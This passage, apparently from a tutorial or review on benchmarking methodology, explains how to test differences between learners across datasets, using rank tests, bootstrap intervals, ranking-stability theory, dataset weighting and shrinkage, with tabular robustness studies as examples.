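Demšar's worked example compares four versions of the tree learner C4.5 by clean ROC-AUC on 14 datasets. The mean ranks are 3.14 with default settings, 2.00 with a tuned minimum leaf size, 2.89 with a tuned pruning setting, and 1.96 with both tuned. F_F is 3.69, above the critical value of 2.85, so the versions differ. But the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any two versions, because it requires a gap of 1.25 in mean rank and the largest gap is 1.18.

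If the aim from the start was to see whether tuning improves on the default, only three comparisons are needed instead of six, so the correction for multiple testing is less strict. With Holm's correction, tuning the leaf size and tuning both settings are then significantly better than the default (p = 0.019 and 0.016), but tuning only the pruning setting is not (p = 0.61). Researchers who propose a new method should therefore compare it with each competing method and not test the competing methods against each other.

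### Rereading a published summary

Vos and Verwer's 2022 paper pools the results of eight ways to train robust trees on eight datasets, with three budgets per dataset. MILP-warm, which uses a solver to improve a GROOT tree, has the highest mean robust accuracy, at 73.5% with a standard error of 1.5 points. The other means range from 69.2% to 72.9%. MILP-warm also has the best mean rank (1.58) and the most wins (17 out of 24). Second place depends on the measure, because the method with a mean of 72.9% has a slightly worse mean rank and fewer wins than one with a mean of 72.6%.

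The eight methods have 101 wins in total across only 24 cases, so about four methods tied for first place on average. Even the method with the lowest mean has seven wins. Tied methods all received the best rank available, which is why the eight mean ranks add up to 22.9 instead of 36. MILP-warm therefore did not necessarily beat the other seven methods in most cases, despite its mean rank of 1.58.

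The standard errors can't show whether MILP-warm's lead of 0.6 points over the runner-up is reliable. They mostly reflect how much the datasets differ in difficulty, which affects both methods and largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If r is the correlation between the two methods' scores across cases, the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2}.$$

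With standard errors of 1.5 and 1.4 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points if the correlation r is 0, 0.5 if r is 0.95 and 0.2 if r is 0.99. The lead could therefore be anything from a third of a standard error to more than two. To narrow this range, readers need the paired differences, which they can calculate from the individual results in the paper's appendix.

The 24 cases are also not independent, because the three budgets for each dataset use the same rows. If results at different budgets on one dataset had a correlation of 0.8, the 24 cases would contain about as much information as 9 independent ones (24/(1 + 2 × 0.8)). The standard error would then be about 2.4 points instead of 1.5.

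The result of the Nemenyi test depends heavily on the number of cases. With eight methods, a difference in mean rank must reach 2.14 to be significant if there are 24 independent cases, but 3.71 if there are eight. The best and worst methods differ by 3.58, which is significant with 24 cases but not with eight. This is only a rough check, because the test assumes average ranks for ties, and averaging over three budgets makes each dataset's ranks somewhat less noisy.

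It would be simpler to average the results over the three budgets within each dataset and run a Wilcoxon test on the eight averages, but the result would not have been significant even if MILP-warm had won on all eight datasets. Eight wins give a p-value of 0.0078, and Holm's correction for comparing MILP-warm with seven other methods requires a p-value of at most 0.0071.

### Why more splits can't replace more datasets

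A claim that A is generally more robust than B is about datasets that nobody has tested yet. The tested datasets are the sample for that claim. Suppose A's true lead varies from one dataset to another with a standard deviation of τ, and each split adds independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. With N datasets and K splits of each,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average lead})=\frac{\tau^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2}{NK}.$$

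More splits reduce only the second term. If τ is 4 points and σ is 5, eight datasets with one split each give a standard error of 2.3 points. Ten splits each reduce it to 1.5, and no number of splits can bring it below 1.4. Using 32 datasets with one split each gives 1.1. Real splits share rows, so adding more reduces the error less than this formula predicts.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TABRELIBENCH*, built a benchmark because they considered the 51 datasets in an existing one, TabArena, too few to study how model performance depends on the properties of a dataset. They used 160 classification datasets and 81 regression datasets, with five splits of each, and gave all the models the same rows. They measured how well the models predict on clean data and how reliable the predicted probabilities are, but not robustness to attacks.

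To see where differences in scores come from, Zhao and colleagues split the score of model m on dataset d into four parts:

$$A_{dm}=\mu+a_d+b_m+c_{dm}.$$

Here μ is the overall average, a_d is how much easier or harder the dataset is for every model, b_m is how much better or worse the model is on average, and c_dm is the model's additional advantage or disadvantage on that dataset. Among tabular foundation models, most of the variation in accuracy came from a_d, and differences in b_m were small. A paired comparison removes a_d but leaves the difference in c_dm, which averages out only over more datasets.

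Datasets from the same source also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated datasets. Biloš and colleagues tested one attack on 24 datasets, six of which belonged to the same family of handwritten-digit data. The attack shrinks the data along the directions in which rows vary most and stretches it along the others. It lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy by an average of 8.3 points across all 24 datasets, but by only 3.5 points without the digit datasets.

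### Bootstrap intervals from 49 datasets

Biloš and colleagues also compared TabPFNv2 with XGBoost on 49 datasets, using ten random seeds for each. They first averaged over the seeds, which left 49 paired differences instead of 490, and then calculated bootstrap intervals. A bootstrap draws at random 49 times from the 49 datasets, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the average difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval.

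| Condition | TabPFNv2 | XGBoost | TabPFNv2's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.4% | 82.8% | 2.6 | 1.0 to 4.7 |
| Flipped labels on central training rows | 82.8% | 78.2% | 4.6 | 3.0 to 6.6 |
| Extra noisy training rows | 84.5% | 82.1% | 2.4 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| Values replaced by their ranks | 75.6% | 73.7% | 2.0 | −1.4 to 5.1 |

The paper's claim that TabPFNv2 leads under every attack is true of the averages, but the last interval includes zero, so the lead there may be due to the choice of datasets. Most of these attacks also corrupt the training data, so the scores aren't robust accuracies at a budget ε.

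Part of each lead existed before the attack. When values were replaced by their ranks, TabPFNv2 lost 9.8 points and XGBoost lost 9.1, so TabPFNv2 was no more resistant to that change. When labels were flipped, TabPFNv2 lost 2.6 points and XGBoost lost 4.6. To show that one method resists an attack better, researchers should calculate an interval for the difference between the two losses.

Bootstrap intervals are less reliable with few datasets. If the differences are normally distributed, the interval is about 4% too narrow with 49 datasets but more than 20% too narrow with eight.

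### How many datasets a stable ranking needs

Zhao and colleagues found that mostly the same models ranked highest in their benchmark as in TabArena, but several of them swapped places. Rankings are likely to change somewhat whenever two benchmarks use different datasets. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tables with text columns, includes a theory of how much change to expect.

The theory treats a benchmark's datasets as a random sample from a larger population. A method's score on a dataset is its average over that population plus normally distributed noise, and the noise has the same standard deviation, σ, for every method and dataset. If two methods truly differ by Δ, a benchmark of N datasets ranks them correctly with probability

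$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt N}{\sigma\sqrt 2}\right).$$

Two independent benchmarks agree on the pair if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². For a true difference of 1 point and a σ of 4 points, the results are:

| Datasets in each benchmark | Chance that one benchmark is right | Chance that two benchmarks agree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69% | 57% |
| 32 | 84% | 73% |
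| 108 | 97% | 94% |

Ranking this pair correctly with 95% probability requires 87 datasets. A fully stable ranking of many methods requires enough datasets to rank the most closely matched pair reliably. Finding the best method usually requires fewer, because only the differences between it and the other methods matter.

The researchers checked how well rankings agree by repeatedly dividing their tables into separate groups. Rankings from two groups of 54 disagreed on about 7% of pairs. They estimate from the fitted curve that two benchmarks of 108 tables would disagree on about 5%, and that one benchmark of that size would disagree with the true ranking on about 3.5%.

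Results on small tables are noisier than results on large ones, so the assumption of equal noise across datasets fails. If two methods disagree on 9 of haberman's 62 test rows, the standard error of the gap between them is 4.8 points. With the same share of disagreements on spambase's 921 test rows, it would be 1.3 points. If the true lead also varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 4 points, a benchmark of tables like haberman would need about 2.2 times as many datasets to be as reliable as a benchmark of tables like spambase, because the variance of the measured lead is larger by that factor.

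*STRABLE* also has a version of the theory in which different methods can suit different kinds of datasets, so some pairs of methods are harder to rank than others. This version still assumes the same leftover noise on every dataset. If the noise varies, the formula is still a reasonable approximation as long as σ² is an average and both benchmarks have a similar mix of dataset sizes. If one benchmark has mostly small tables and the other mostly large ones, their rankings may never agree, because the best method may depend on size.

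### Weighting by dataset size

Weighting each dataset by its number of rows favors the more precise scores that large test sets give, but the largest dataset can then dominate the average. Spambase has 60% of the 7,620 rows in the seven datasets listed in the first section, so it largely determines their row-weighted average. GROOT's average robust accuracy on the seven is 79.3% with equal weights and 83.9% with weights proportional to rows.

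Weighting by rows makes sense if the datasets are samples from one population, such as patients from several hospitals, and the aim is to estimate accuracy for a typical patient. To estimate the average lead over different kinds of datasets, the most precise weights are

$$w_k=\frac{1}{\tau^2+s_k^2},$$

where s_k is the standard error of the lead on dataset k and τ is again the variation in the true lead. With τ = 4 points and the standard errors above, a table like spambase gets about 2.2 times the weight of one like haberman, although it has 15 times as many rows. If τ is much larger than the standard errors, the weights are almost equal.

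These weights can also introduce bias. If A does better on large tables, giving those tables more weight raises A's average lead. Researchers should therefore report the equally weighted average too.

### Shrinking noisy results

A hierarchical model uses the results from all the datasets to improve the estimate for each one. It assumes that the true leads vary around an average μ with a standard deviation of τ. For a measured lead d_k, the estimated true lead is

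$$\hat\theta_k=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_k^2}\,(d_k-\mu).$$

The noisier the result, the closer the estimate moves to the average. Suppose the average lead is 2 points, τ is 4 points, and A leads by 11.3 points on one dataset. The estimate shrinks to 5.8 points if that dataset has 62 test rows, but only to 10.5 if it has 921. The largest leads on small tables tend to be partly luck, and this shrinkage corrects for that.

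The method needs a good estimate of τ, which a handful of datasets can't provide. With eight datasets, the 95% interval for τ runs from about two thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate, even if the test sets are large enough to add no noise. Shrinkage can also hide an effect of n. If B is truly better on small tables, shrinking their noisy results towards the overall average makes them look more like the results on large tables. Researchers can instead shrink each result towards the value that a regression on n and d predicts.

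Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation*, instead adjust for difficulty with item response theory, a method from exam scoring. It estimates the difficulty of each test row and the ability of each classifier, so two classifiers with the same number of correct answers can get different scores. Each dataset is then treated as a tournament in which the more able classifier of every pair wins, and a rating system similar to those used in chess combines the results. In a test on clean data, they found that only 15% of the datasets were truly challenging and that half of the datasets were enough for a comparable evaluation. But the tournaments record only which classifier won, so a narrow win on 62 rows counts as much as a clear win on 10,000.

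### Reporting by bands of n and d

Researchers can also report results separately for small and large datasets. In the invented example at the start of this section, C has the highest mean on the two small datasets, at 75.0% to A's 72.0%. On the two large ones, A's mean is 61.5% and C's is 51.0%. Someone who knows the size of their own dataset will find these means more useful than any choice of overall winner.

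Four bands, combining few or many rows with few or many columns, require at least 24 datasets, six in each, before a Wilcoxon test could be significant in every band. If we divide the seven datasets from the first section at 1,000 rows and 10 columns, three have few rows and few columns, three have few rows and many columns, one has many of both, and none has many rows and few columns. Researchers should report these counts, and they should choose the boundaries before they see any scores.

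*STRABLE* sorts its tables by a property and compares how methods rank on the lowest and highest thirds. When the property was the average number of words per cell, the two rankings were almost unrelated. But rankings on small groups of tables vary by chance, so when *STRABLE* compared fields of application, it also ranked the methods on random groups of the same size. Only the ranking for food tables differed from the overall ranking by clearly more than the rankings for random groups did.

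Grouping datasets into bands of n and d may be less informative than grouping them in other ways. Zhao and colleagues tried to predict scores from 62 properties of each classification dataset, including its size. They could partly predict which datasets would be hard for tabular foundation models in general, but could barely predict which of these models would do best. The result was similar when they changed the set of models. Across all 16 methods, including XGBoost, the number of training rows was only weakly related to typical accuracy, whereas class overlap was strongly related to it.

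If a lead is significant in one band but not in another, that doesn't show that the lead differs between them. Suppose A leads by 5 points on small tables and 3 points on large ones, each with a standard error of 2 points. Only the first lead is significant, but the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, so A's lead could easily be the same on both.
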